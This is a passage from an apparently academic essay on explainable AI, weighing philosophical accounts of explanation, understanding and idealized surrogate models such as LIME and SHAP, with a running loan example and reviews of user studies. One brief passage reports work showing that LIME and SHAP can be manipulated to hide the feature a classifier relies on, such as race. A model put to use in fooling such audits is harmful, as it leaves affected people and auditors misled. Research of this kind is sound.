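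They make similar claims for three other theories. Hempel's inductive-statistical model uses laws that make an outcome highly probable, Salmon's causal-mechanical model traces physical processes and their interactions, and the "new mechanist" view shows how parts and their activities regularly produce a phenomenon.

Páez replies that their thesis is trivial if an explanation is just whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if an explanation is a true text that someone could always write. One of his objections to the deductive version is that very different settings of the weights can perform equally well, so nobody can verify which setting produced a given output. This seems to confuse inferring the weights from data with finding out which weights a system uses. The textbook definition he quotes concerns only whether a large enough training set could rule out all settings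 but one. Someone who has only the data cannot recover the weights, but the company can read them from a file. For example, swapping the first two hidden units in the lender's network would not change any decision, so an applicant could never detect the swap, but the lender could see it in the file.

Páez's better objection rests on Hempel's requirement that laws be general. Hempel excluded statements that only summarize a finite set of particular facts, and a list of weights describes a single artefact. This counts against calling the weights laws, although it matters less if we don't insist on Hempel's theory, and Páez notes that philosophers now consider both of Hempel's models outdated. He also argues that, in the statistical model, a law connecting inputs with correct outputs would only repeat that the network is reliable. We already expect a good cat classifier to recognize cats, and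 that expectation doesn't explain how it recognized a particular one.

Páez's objection to the two causal theories is that a network is a mathematical structure, so talk of signals passing between its units is only an analogy. The hardware does involve physical causes, but nobody could match them to the calculations, and different runs can use different physical components. This is a reasonable objection to Salmon's theory, which requires physical processes. It has less force against Woodward's account of causation, which is based on interventions. If a clerk enters a lower debt and the lender's system then prints an approval, the debt made a causal difference. Páez thinks an account like Woodward's would have suited neural networks better. He reports that Erasmus and colleagues avoided such theories because they thought the theories depended too much on people's practical interests to fit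 the claim that complexity never prevents explanation.

Páez also points out that all four theories explain individual events, so even if they apply to neural networks, they explain one output at a time and not the model as a whole. He doubts that the field's methods give real explanations, and *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) reports that Juan Durán also denies that current XAI models qualify as genuine explanations.

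The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Erasmus and colleagues accept that a longer explanation may be harder to understand, and say they make no claim about its quality. Their thesis is plausible as a claim about what counts as an explanation, but a lender could meet that standard by sending Ana a hundred billion numbers she could not understand.

### From one decision to the model

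If a complete list of causes isn't enough to understand a decision, Páez thinks the local objectual understanding that Grimm describes is also needed. His reason is that a person can answer what-if questions about one event only if she knows something about the system behind it.

Ana can't tell from her letter, for example, what would happen if she waited a year. To work that out, she needs a fact about the model that isn't in her file.

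Wei reaches a similar result in formal logic. Write t : φ for "t explains φ", and K for "the person knows that". In the logics on which Wei builds, a person knows why φ is true if there is some explanation t such that K(t : φ). To understand why, she needs two explanations, t<sub>1</sub> and t<sub>2</sub>, such that

K(t<sub>2</sub> : (t<sub>1</sub> : φ))

In the two-step definition of understanding, t<sub>1</sub> explains φ, and t<sub>2</sub> explains why t<sub>1</sub> explains φ. In Ana's case, φ is the lender's refusal, t<sub>1</sub> is her low income, and t<sub>2</sub> would be the part of the lender's rule that makes an income of 35 too low for someone with her debt and one year in her job. Wei's new system replaces this definition with a scale from minimal to ideal understanding. It keeps Strevens's principle that there is no understanding without explanation, so a person can accept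 that Ana needs to know something about the model and still hold that understanding requires explanation.

Ana might learn about the model by experimenting, for example with an online form from the lender that lets her change her details and see the decision. Páez says such tinkering isn't genuine counterfactual reasoning, because it gives people only generalizations based on very few cases. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier part of the same paper, where he describes adjusting a lever or an input and watching the effects as a way to begin understanding a system.

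How much Ana can learn from the form depends on the model. The lender's rule is simple enough that she could guess all of it after a modest number of attempts. A model with 20 yes-or-no features has 1,048,576 possible inputs, so she would learn very little about it from a few attempts unless she already had a good idea of how the features combine.

Páez's stronger argument, in the later chapter, is that to reason about what would have happened, a person needs to know which alternatives are possible and which features change together. Ana's form lets her raise her income while keeping her years in the job the same, and she was misled when she assumed she could do this by changing jobs. Methods that change one feature and hold the rest fixed can show her how to change the output without showing why it changes.

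### Functional and mechanistic understanding

Páez also thinks XAI shouldn't settle for functional understanding, which he distinguishes from mechanistic understanding, following Tania Lombrozo and Daniel Wilkenfeld. They give two answers to why an alarm clock beeps. The mechanistic answer is that the circuit between the buzzer and the power source has closed. The functional answer is that the owner set the clock to wake her up. A person can have the functional understanding without knowing anything about circuits. Functional understanding also involves a standard that the mechanism alone doesn't supply, because someone who knows what the clock is for can tell when it has gone wrong.

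Functional reasoning seems to require less effort, and people often prefer it. Páez cites an experiment by Lombrozo and Nicholas Gwynne in which people were more likely to extend a property to new cases when they understood it through its function. He infers that functional understanding would help users conclude that similar inputs lead to similar decisions.

Páez nevertheless argues that XAI needs more than functional understanding. If people know only how a model's outputs vary with its inputs, they have to take those outputs on trust. They can't tell whether a pattern that held in past data will continue in new data. Methods that aim at functional understanding are also more likely to cater to what users want to hear, and so to oversimplify. And when a decision harms someone, nobody can assign responsibility on the basis of the model's past accuracy alone. Páez makes an exception for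 book and film recommendations, where most users have little reason to look for a mechanism.

Part of this argument depends on using "functional" in two senses, one about a thing's purpose and the other about how its inputs affect its outputs. The alarm clock's function is its purpose. The purpose of the lender's model is to avoid loans that people won't repay, but a person could know this without knowing that the lender considers how long applicants have held their jobs. She could also know exactly how time in a job, income and debt affect the decision without knowing why the lender wanted such a model. Experiments on how people reason about purposes therefore don't show that people find patterns of inputs and outputs easy to understand.

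Methods that look only at inputs and outputs can help with the legitimate worry about new data. LIME explained the husky classifier without using its internals, and its explanations led most of the students to notice the snow. Knowing the model's mechanism may not be enough either. *Stop comparing spells* compares a medical model that relies on the physiology of the heartbeat with one that predicts equally well from hospital coding practices. A doctor might be able to read both models equally easily, but she needs some knowledge of medicine to see that only one captures a biological mechanism.

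Páez's own recommendation that people come to understand a black-box model through a surrogate has a further problem. Even a decision tree that gives nearly the same outputs as a neural network will not show how the network computes them. By the standard of the 2019 paper, the surrogate provides functional understanding. In the later chapter, Páez accepts that we should see the relation between a surrogate and its target in functional terms. He still prefers a surrogate for the whole model over explanations of single decisions, because it shows how the features work together. That is a reason to prefer general patterns over isolated ones, and it doesn't require anyone to know the model's mechanism.

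### Explanation defined by understanding

Fleisher agrees with Páez that understanding should be the basic concept, but he keeps the concept of explanation. He defines an explanation as an act of communication that conveys information about causal patterns to help particular people understand. He uses this definition to define three terms that researchers often confuse. *Transparent* and *interpretable* both mean that a given person can understand the model to a sufficient degree. A model is *explainable* to a person if and only if it comes with an XAI method whose output provides an explanation that enables her to understand why the system made its decision.

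Transparency and interpretability concern the model, while explainability concerns a decision. A model could therefore be explainable to Ana without being interpretable for her. If Grimm is right, she would still need to understand the model to some degree, but this could be less than the "sufficient degree" that interpretability requires. Fleisher says his arguments don't depend on whether one kind of understanding reduces to the other.

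His definition of "explainable" requires only that the person be in a position to understand. A lender could meet this requirement by sending Ana a good letter, even if she never opens it. A list of a hundred billion weights would not meet it, because the list would not put any human reader in a position to understand. Strevens could call the same list a correct explanation that nobody grasps. The two accounts describe the engineer's situation differently, but both imply that she needs something simpler. Fleisher thinks a partly false surrogate, such as LIME's, can meet that need because he regards it as an idealization.

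In *Against understanding (as a condition on explanation)*, Skow denies that theories of explanation can be judged by the idea that explanation is what produces understanding, though many philosophers judge them this way. If he is right, Fleisher can't show that his theory of explanation is correct by pointing to the central place it gives understanding. Fleisher could still defend his definitions as a description of what XAI developers should provide.

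Páez would rather change the name of the field to "understandable AI". He thinks researchers have three options if theories of scientific explanation don't apply to machine learning. They can stipulate a definition of explanation, drop the requirement that explanations be true, or accept that the word has no single meaning in their field. He chooses the last because he thinks decision trees, rules and typical examples have nothing in common except that they are meant to help people understand. His proposal may differ little from ordinary usage in the field. Longo, Brcic and colleagues, including Páez, keep the old name in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) and say that the main goal of explanations is to make a model understandable to the people concerned.

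A new name would be useful only if researchers could tell when someone understands a model. Páez proposes judging understanding by what a person can do with the model, such as predict the effect of a change, repair the system, profit from it or game it. Researchers can observe these abilities directly and choose different tasks for different users. One of his examples is a set of short lists of if-then rules for predicting strokes, about as complex as the scoring systems doctors already use. The rules performed about as well as one standard type of black-box model trained on the same data. Páez presents them as surrogates for a black-box model, but they predict strokes directly from patient data. A doctor who uses them can read the actual reasons for a prediction, so she doesn't have to choose between an explanation and an understandable substitute.

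People can also use a system successfully without understanding much about it, so the choice of task matters. If Ana follows the advice in her letter and raises her income to 60 while staying in her job, she will get the loan. She could do this without knowing that years in a job count at all. To find out whether she understands the lender's model, a researcher would have to ask her about cases that the letter doesn't mention, such as Ben's.

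## Can a simplified and partly false account of a model give real understanding?

If Ana receives a LIME explanation of why the lender refused her, she reads the coefficients of a linear model, although the lender's rule isn't linear. A decision tree that imitates a neural network similarly misrepresents the network. Some critics conclude that post hoc explanations cannot give anyone real understanding. Their opponents reply that scientists learn from false models all the time.

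### The rationalization objection

Cynthia Rudin argues that post hoc explanations must be wrong, because an explanation completely faithful to what a model computes would equal the model, and nobody would then need the original (quoted in Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*). Babic and colleagues (2021), writing about AI in health care, call explainability "fool's gold". In their view, a rationale that an algorithm generates after a prediction need not have any causal connection with it, but still leaves people thinking they understand the model better. They call this "ersatz understanding".

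Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection and reconstructs it as an argument with three premises:

1. The surrogate computes a different function from the black-box model.
2. The surrogate's fidelity is imperfect, so its outputs sometimes differ from the model's.
3. An explanation with both of these features probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

It follows that post hoc explanations do not provide a significant degree of understanding. This claim is weaker than Babic and colleagues' because it allows that people gain some genuine understanding, though too little to be useful. Fleisher chose it because it is easier to defend and would still show that the methods are inadequate. He accepts the first two premises. Developers use surrogates because they work differently from the original, and a readable surrogate with perfect fidelity would make the original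 unnecessary. He therefore has to show that the third premise is false.

Rudin's conclusion is also stronger than her argument supports. An explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. "With an income of 60, you would have got the loan" is true of Ana, though it describes only one point on the lender's rule. Rudin's argument applies better to surrogates for a whole model, but it shows only that some of a surrogate's outputs must differ from the model's. It doesn't show how many differ, or whether the differences matter to the person reading the explanation.

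### Useful falsehoods in science

Fleisher's main counterexample to the third premise is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, with R a constant. The law belongs to a model in which molecules take up almost no space and do not attract one another. Real molecules do both, and the van der Waals equation corrects for this:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

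Here a represents the attraction between molecules and b the space they occupy. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the two equations give pressures that differ by less than half a per cent. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about a quarter higher than the other equation. Physicists know roughly where the simple law stops working, and a student who learns it gains some understanding of gases.

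The ideal gas law contains an idealization, a deliberate falsehood that helps people see what matters. Fleisher takes three benefits of idealization from the philosophy of science. The first is simplification, which makes a model easy enough to use or, for very complex systems, possible to understand. The second is flagging. When physicists set the interaction between molecules to zero, they signal that the interaction makes no important difference under ordinary conditions. Their colleagues know that molecules interact, so they don't take the zero literally.

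The third benefit is that a simplified model can focus on one causal pattern among many. Vampire bats must feed every night, and bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for those that have not. Biologists use an iterated prisoner's dilemma to explain how this sharing could evolve. In this game, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and they do better in the long run by returning favours. The model assumes an infinite population, asexual reproduction and encounters between exactly two bats. Sexual reproduction and limited numbers do affect which traits spread, but biologists leave them out because their effects would make the pattern of reciprocity hard to see.

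### Fleisher's case for LIME

Fleisher argues that LIME provides all three benefits. It replaces a neural network with a linear equation that a person could calculate with pen and paper. It flags the parts of a photograph that made no important difference by greying them out. It considers only small changes to the input, so it focuses on the changes a loan applicant is most likely to be able to make. Some features that LIME gives no weight would reverse the decision if they changed enough, but Fleisher considers this distortion acceptable, like the infinite population of bats.

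He treats these benefits as evidence that a falsehood is an idealization, but accepts that they don't prove it. Anyone can make a model simpler by making it false, but a good idealized model must also fit the observations and make useful predictions.

The comparison works well for simplification, but whether it works for flagging depends on the reader. A physicist recognizes the zero in the gas law as a deliberate falsehood, but Ana has no independent knowledge of the lender's model. If LIME gives her years in the job a weight of zero, she will probably conclude that they never count.

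Focus also depends on what LIME leaves out. The surrogate for the narrowest neighbourhood around Ana's application gave every feature a weight of zero. It had perfect local fidelity, but Ana couldn't learn from it why she was refused. This supports Fleisher's view that fidelity and understanding are different. It also means a lender can't defend an explanation merely by reporting high fidelity.

Fleisher also asks how anyone can know that a surrogate isn't just a plausible story if nobody fully understands the original model. He answers that scientists are in the same position with bat evolution and subatomic particles, which they can understand only through models, and that they judge those models by how well they predict and explain. A company with a black-box model has one advantage over a biologist, because it can run the model on any input and compare the result with the surrogate's.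 This makes a good surrogate easier to defend and leaves the company little excuse for using one it hasn't checked.

Fleisher notes that Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter had also noticed that XAI methods resemble scientific models, but drew the opposite conclusion. They took the resemblance as a reason to doubt that most of these methods provide understanding, though they made an exception for counterfactual explanations.

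### Sullivan's test

Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that falsehood is not in itself the problem, but she objects that he shows what feature attribution methods aim to do without establishing that they succeed.

She contrasts the ideal gas law with a model that RIVM, the Dutch health institute, built in 2021 to measure the spread of nitrogen pollution. The model assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the assumption was later removed. Like the gas law, the model contained a deliberate falsehood that made calculation easier, but this one distorted the answer to a question people wanted the model to settle, namely who was responsible for the pollution.

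Sullivan's framework, SIDEs (Separating Idealization from Deceptive Explanations), is meant to tell these cases apart. Developers first decide what purpose an explanation should serve in a particular setting. They then choose an idealization practice, a recognized way of simplifying and the justification for it. Each practice has ideals, such as isolating the features that made a difference, and developers need rules that make those ideals testable. Finally, they check that users understand the explanation's purpose and limits. An idealization fails if it falls short at any of these steps, or if the steps do not fit together.

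To try out the framework, Sullivan assumes that XAI follows Michael Strevens's minimalist practice, which allows a model to distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. The ideal gas law passes this test at low pressure and high temperature. A more accurate equation includes terms for the interactions between molecules, but under those conditions each term contributes almost nothing, so physicists can confirm that leaving them out did not matter.

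She offers three possible rules for applying the minimalist test to XAI. Let b be the black-box model and e the surrogate:

- **Map:** b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- **Elimination:** b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, where X is the set of all features.
- **Prob:** P(rule(x)) > t, which means that one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold t.

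The map rule compares only outputs, so a surrogate could pass it and still give the wrong reasons. Elimination checks the reasons for one decision at a time. Ana has an income of 35, a debt of 20 and one year in her job. If we take "removing" a feature to mean letting it have any value, the rule gives these results for her refusal:

| Features the explanation mentions | Features it leaves out | Would the lender refuse her whatever the omitted values were? |
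|---|---|---|
| Income, debt | Years in job | Yes, because 35 − 20 is below both thresholds |
| Income, years in job | Debt | Yes, because even 35 − 0 is below 40 |
| Income | Debt, years in job | No, because she would get the loan with no debt and two years in her job |
| Debt, years in job | Income | No, because she would get the loan with an income of 60 |

Ana could have left out either her debt or her time in her job, but not both, so an explanation that mentions only income fails. One that mentions income and debt passes, and her time in her job made no difference to this refusal.

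But the same explanation is a poor guide if Ana wants to know how to get a loan. With an income of 40, a second year in her job would get her approved. This is why Sullivan starts by asking what an explanation is for. An account of why the lender refused Ana can legitimately leave out tenure, but advice about what to do next would mislead her if it did.

Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP fail the map rule because their agreement with the black-box model is too low. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination, but these methods are easy to manipulate, which she thinks suggests that they do not reliably satisfy it.

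This verdict is less damaging to Fleisher than it looks, because he does not rely only on Strevens. The bat model distorts factors that make a difference, so it would fail the minimalist test too. Fleisher follows the philosopher Angela Potochnik in allowing such distortions when they reveal a pattern that people care about. By that standard, LIME can leave out real influences and still provide understanding. But it would not give Ana understanding if it left out tenure, because the pattern she cares about is what would get her the loan.

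### Why true counterfactuals can fail

Sullivan argues that counterfactual explanations are idealized too, even though developers can check each one by running the black-box model. A developer has to select a few counterfactuals from a very large number, and this choice implies that the others matter less.

She finds that counterfactual methods often confuse two questions: how the model's output depends on its inputs, and how a person could act in the world to change those inputs. To answer the first, a developer may vary one feature and hold the rest fixed, even if people can't do this in real life. To answer the second, the developer needs to know how the features affect each other. For example, a new job would reset Ana's tenure, but testing the lender's model could not have shown her that.

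A method for giving advice would therefore need a causal model of the applicant's circumstances. Sullivan cites a survey by Karimi and colleagues, which reports that most work on such advice does not aim for one. She regards this as a failure of idealization, but thinks the same group's probabilistic method, which works with imperfect causal knowledge, might succeed.

Advice can also leave out the main reason for a decision when the applicant can't change that reason. Sullivan accepts this omission if the company makes clear that it is giving advice and not explaining the decision. She and Philippe Verreault-Julien have proposed calling such statements recommendations.

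### How well current surrogates perform

The measured fidelity of current methods is too low to settle the question. Sullivan reports that in 2019 tests by Lakkaraju and colleagues, the best method agreed with the black-box model nearly 85 per cent of the time, and LIME often scored lower.

Whether 85 per cent is good enough depends on where the errors fall. Suppose a surrogate for the lender approves only applicants whose income exceeds their debt by at least 40, and that 15 per cent of applicants have at least two years in their job and a difference of at least 20 but below 40. The surrogate will match the lender on the other 85 per cent of applications. Like the Dutch model, it will be systematically wrong about one group, in this case people like Ben, whom the lender approves. Nobody who studies the surrogate will learn that tenure counts.

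Different methods can also give different explanations of the same decision, which Krishna and colleagues called the disagreement problem in 2022. LIME and SHAP, for example, may pick out different features as the most important. Some of these differences are harmless, as in Ana's case, because the methods answer different questions. But someone who sees only the ranked lists of features can't tell whether they conflict or answer different questions.

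Fleisher acknowledges that XAI methods may currently often produce poorly supported models, and that successful uses may be rare. He attributes this to the field being young and doesn't think it shows that the approach is misguided. *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, the abstract of a later talk published by the Central New York Humanities Corridor, suggests that treating explanations as idealized models can "partially alleviate" the disagreement problem.

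Explanations can also change when the decision does not. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez describes how Ghorbani and colleagues altered inputs in ways people could not see. The model gave the altered inputs the same label, but feature attribution methods gave very different explanations. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) claims that this instability cannot be corrected, because it follows from approximating a complex function with a simpler one. That seems too strong, since a lender that fitted one global surrogate and showed it to every applicant would give them all the same simplified account. The instability of local methods comes at least partly from fitting a new surrogate for each decision, often to random samples.

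Deliberate concealment is a more serious threat. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that they could make LIME and SHAP produce explanations that hid the feature a classifier relied on most. A lender could in principle use this technique to conceal its reliance on race. This would distort what the applicant most needs to know, and no theory of idealization would justify that.

Developers also cannot assume that a sensible-looking explanation reflects the model's reasoning. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examines a training technique that uses saliency maps, which mark the areas of a picture that most influenced the output, to guide an image model towards the relevant part. The improvement in these maps carried over well to explanations from closely related methods, but less reliably to LIME, SHAP and other methods that alter the input or build a surrogate model. A developer who looked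 only at saliency maps could therefore overestimate how much the training changed the model.

### Combining several models

Sullivan's main remedy is to use several surrogates rather than expect one to do everything. Chemists use two models of molecular bonding with incompatible assumptions because each is useful for different purposes. XAI developers could similarly combine LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, so that each covers some of the others' weaknesses. This might also make deception harder. Attacks that Slack and colleagues designed against LIME did not work against SHAP, although attacks designed against SHAP affected LIME.

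However, someone would have to decide how to weigh conflicting explanations, and Sullivan offers no rule for this. Chemists know enough about bonding to choose the right model for a problem, but Ana would have three accounts of her refusal and no similar knowledge to help her choose among them. Sullivan cites evidence that multiple explanations can confuse and overload people, and suggests that this approach may be better suited to engineers who audit models than to the general public.

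She also accepts that XAI may need its own kind of idealization. Scientists usually ignore local details to find a general pattern, whereas LIME distorts the general pattern to describe one case. Developers would still have to show that this is a good way to gain understanding, and she warns them against declaring success just by inventing a new category.

### Toy surrogate models

Páez calls global surrogates toy surrogate models when they are simple enough for lay people to use, after the very simple models scientists use to explore complicated phenomena. Short lists of rules and small decision trees are typical toy surrogates.

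Páez denies that toy surrogates are idealizations in either of the two usual senses. Galilean idealizations are temporary simplifications that scientists hope to remove when they have better mathematics or faster computers. Removing the simplifications from a toy surrogate would be pointless because the result would be the original black-box model. Toy surrogates are not minimalist idealizations either. Strevens's account of these requires a single correct set of factors that made the difference, but developers can often build many equally accurate surrogates that use different features. Páez attributes this to the absence of a known truth that the surrogates must match.

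Ana's case suggests instead that having several good explanations doesn't mean there is no truth about the model. The lender's rule is fully known, yet two different explanations of her refusal pass the elimination test, one citing income and debt and the other income and years in the job, and both are correct. A surrogate that omits years in the job is wrong about the lender, however many applications it predicts correctly.

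Páez therefore applies his practical test of understanding to toy surrogates. A user understands the black-box model if she can see how its main features combine to produce an output and can match those features to things she recognizes in the world. The surrogate must approximate the original's performance reasonably well, and developers must test it on users. But Páez cites a survey in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included a user study.

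Two models that perform equally well can still give different outputs. If each is right about 90 per cent of patients but they make their mistakes on different people, they can disagree about as many as 20 per cent. To use a simplified model to support claims about the original, a developer has to compare the two models' outputs directly.

Páez's best example is a decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a random forest that classified patients as at high or low risk of type II diabetes. The tree performed worse than the forest but better than other simple models. It showed, for example, that lower cholesterol combined with lower tobacco consumption significantly affected a patient's classification. Páez says patients could use this information to change their habits. But the tree describes how the forest classifies people, and a change that improves someone's classification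 may not reduce her risk of diabetes. Páez accepts that surrogates such as this tree don't supply causal knowledge, and sees them as a starting point for finding it.

Another of his examples, like the rules for predicting strokes, is built directly from data and isn't a surrogate in the usual sense. Jung and colleagues used 165,000 court cases to build a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The checklist used only two features, age and previous failure to appear in court, and did as well as random forests that used 64.

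### What users need to know about a surrogate

Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations by comparing them with human ones. Medical experts often give explanations that don't match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on them anyway. This shows that an inaccurate explanation can be useful, but relying on an explanation isn't the same as understanding. Hatherley and colleagues make the more limited claim that post hoc explanations can improve functional understanding, for example by helping doctors predict how a change in the input will affect the output. They recommend combining these explanations with information about the system's reliability, training data and known difficult cases, and about its designers' decisions.

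Users also need to know the surrogate's limits. Physicists can use the ideal gas law safely because they know at what pressures it fails, but nobody has comparable knowledge of most surrogates. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) points out that probing is generally the only way to find out where a post hoc explanation departs from the system, and by how much.

Probing can show roughly how often a surrogate disagrees with its model. If a lender compares the two on 1,000 randomly chosen applications and finds no disagreement, it can be about 95 per cent confident that they disagree on no more than 0.3 per cent of similar applications. But any remaining disagreements could all concern one small group, and the estimate may not hold if the mix of applicants changes. The lender should therefore check important groups separately and report the direction of any errors it finds.

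Ana can't do these checks herself, so she depends on the lender for the results. She needs to know which people and which changes her explanation covers, but not the fidelity score or the equation for LIME. The lender could add to her letter, "These figures apply to someone who has been in their job for one year. After two years, the income you need will be lower." She still wouldn't know the exact rule, but she would know not to apply her figure of 60 to Ben.

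## What can people do after an explanation that they could not do before?

If the lender adds the sentence about two years in a job to Ana's letter, she may say the letter is clear, but people often feel they understand a system when they don't. A better check is to give her a task that requires understanding the system and compare her answers with those of people who never saw the explanation.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

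Páez proposes judging understanding by what people can do. The relevant abilities fall into roughly six groups. A person can *recognize* what an output means, for example that a score of 0 is a refusal. She can *assess* whether the output is acceptable, *predict* what the system will do next, and *intervene* by changing the input or the system to get a different result. She can *explain* which causes or components produced an output. She can also *design* the system by specifying its parts and how they work together. Training a neural network doesn't count as designing it in this sense, because the developers don't specify how it will reach its answers.

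The later abilities are usually harder, but the order isn't strict. A programmer might be able to explain exactly how the lender's model reached a refusal but know too little about lending to judge whether the refusal was reasonable. People also need different abilities. Ana needs to intervene on her own application, while an auditor looking for discrimination needs to assess the model's decisions and predict whether it will keep treating groups equally.

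Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) use a simpler division in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*. They distinguish comprehension, or knowing that something is so, from enabledness, or knowing how to do something, and say that each can be shallow or deep. One of their examples is a short program that prints the song about 99 bottles on a wall, repeating the verse with one fewer bottle each time until none are left. A learner with shallow comprehension knows that the program repeats the verse as long as the count is above zero. With deep comprehension, she also notices that it will print "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness lets her make the song start at 77, and deep enabledness lets her rewrite the program to correct the grammar.

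Buschmeier and colleagues think comprehension and enabledness generally depend on each other, but a test of one can miss the other. If Ana can repeat that time in a job matters, she has some comprehension of the lender's rule, but she may still be unable to work out what the lender would do with Ben's application.

### Four tests and what they miss

A model's simulatability is how well a person can predict its output on a new or altered input. In forward simulation tests, the person sees a new input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation tests, the person sees an input with its output and predicts the output after a change to the input. In other experiments, people try to spot a system's errors, or they make a decision with the system's help and researchers score the decision.

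A good score in forward simulation suggests that the person has learned something that carries over to new cases, but how strongly it suggests this depends on the cases tested. For example, two people might have mistaken ideas about the lender. One has read Ana's first letter and believes that anyone with an income of 60 gets the loan. The other believes that income has to exceed debt by at least 40, regardless of the applicant's time in the job. The table compares their predictions with the lender's decisions.

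| Income, debt, years in job | Prediction from "income of 60" | Prediction from "difference of 40" | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 1 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 62, 20, 1 | approve | approve | approve |
| 65, 30, 1 | approve | refuse | refuse |
| 45, 20, 3 (Ben) | refuse | refuse | approve |

Both people would get full marks on a test with only the first two applicants. The third applicant reveals the first mistake, and only Ben reveals the second. A researcher therefore has to include cases where the likely misunderstandings lead to wrong answers.

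Counterfactual simulation, in which a person predicts a model's output after an input is changed, can separate features that usually go together. If a lender's applicants who have been in their jobs longer also tend to earn more, a person could predict the model's decisions on ordinary applications well by looking only at time in the job. She would do worse if the researcher raised an applicant's income and left time in the job unchanged. However, she may predict the decision on one altered application correctly by using knowledge that applies only to that applicant.

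To spot an error, a person needs to know the right answer as well as what the system will do. Someone might predict a bad decision perfectly and still see nothing wrong with it, while a doctor can recognize an absurd diagnosis without knowing anything about the model that produced it.

Explanations are often meant to improve people's decisions, but it is hard to judge from those decisions whether people understood. They can succeed by following advice they don't understand, as Ana could with her letter, and they may not improve because they were already doing well.

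### Which explanations improve prediction

Early simulation tests often revealed the answer. LIME's explanation of an input can include the model's predicted probability, so a person who sees it can state the output without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed tests to avoid this. In their forward test, people studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and answered the same questions again. In the counterfactual test, people saw explanations for the original inputs and predicted the outputs for altered versions. The questions included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, so people could not succeed by assuming that the model was always correct.

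Hase and Bansal compared LIME with four other explanation methods in a study of 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students worked with two neural networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Of the four other methods, Anchor gives a rule under which the output will very probably stay the same. Decision Boundary shows a series of changes to the input that reverses the output. Prototype uses a different kind of model, which classifies an input by its similarity to known cases and shows the most similar one. The fourth was a composite of LIME and these three methods.

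Without explanations, the students correctly predicted 63 per cent of the outputs for reviews and 71 per cent for incomes. LIME raised their accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 2 to 20). Prototype raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (about 1 to 18). No other method produced a statistically significant gain. The composite gave students the most information and was among the methods they rated highest, but it improved their accuracy by only 4 points on reviews and less than half a point on incomes.

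Even the two positive results are weak evidence. Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold we would expect about one to look significant by chance. They also had only about four student tests for each combination of method and dataset, and they advise caution because the confidence intervals are so wide. The experiment therefore shows only that any benefit from the other methods was too small or too variable for a study of this size to detect.

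One of the failures resembles Ana's problem with her letter. The model classified a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for this output. In the altered review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and there were two other changes. The model classified this version as negative. Anchor's rule no longer applied, so it didn't help the students with the new case. After seeing explanations from the various methods, the students got 7 of 13 answers right.

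Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, point out that practice could account for some of the improvement, because every student took the test first without explanations and then with them. In their own study, they assigned different people to different conditions and removed the explanations during the test. The 1,150 online participants completed three rounds, each with five training images followed by a test on seven new ones. During training, participants saw the model's label for each image and, in most groups, a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. They could look back at the training images during the test, so they had less to remember.

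The measure of a method's usefulness was

Utility = P(correct prediction after training with explanations) / P(correct prediction after training without them)

where a correct prediction matches the model's output, whether or not the output is true. A value above 1 means that the explanations helped. One group saw heatmaps that had nothing to do with the model, to check whether any heatmap would make people pay more attention.

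The first task was a version of the husky and wolf problem. Averaged over the three rounds, people without explanations correctly predicted the model's label 62 per cent of the time. People shown Grad-CAM heatmaps, the best of the six heatmap methods, did so 82 per cent of the time, a utility of 1.34. The unrelated heatmaps lowered accuracy slightly. This experiment had the comparison group that Ribeiro and colleagues' husky study lacked, and its results suggest that Ribeiro's students did learn from the explanations.

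The second task involved leaves from two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The best method raised accuracy from 75 to 85 per cent. In the third task, the model often confused kit foxes with red foxes. People predicted its label correctly about 60 per cent of the time without explanations, and none of the methods improved on that.

Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps fail on foxes because they show which part of an image the model uses but not what it detects there. If a heatmap highlights the ears, a person still doesn't know whether the model responds to pointed ears or broad ones. They found that methods helped less when the highlighted areas of the two kinds of image looked more alike, which supports this idea, but the evidence comes from only three tasks. The idea would explain why the husky problem was so much easier, because anyone can see the difference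 between snow and grass. A feature attribution can leave Ana with a similar gap if it shows that her time in the job counted but not that the second year is what matters.

The study also compared usefulness with a standard measure of faithfulness, which is how much the model's score drops when the pixels a heatmap marks as important are removed. More faithful heatmaps weren't more useful, and some of the most faithful were among the least useful. A developer therefore can't assume that improving a heatmap's faithfulness score will help anyone understand the model.

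### A predictable model with unnoticed errors

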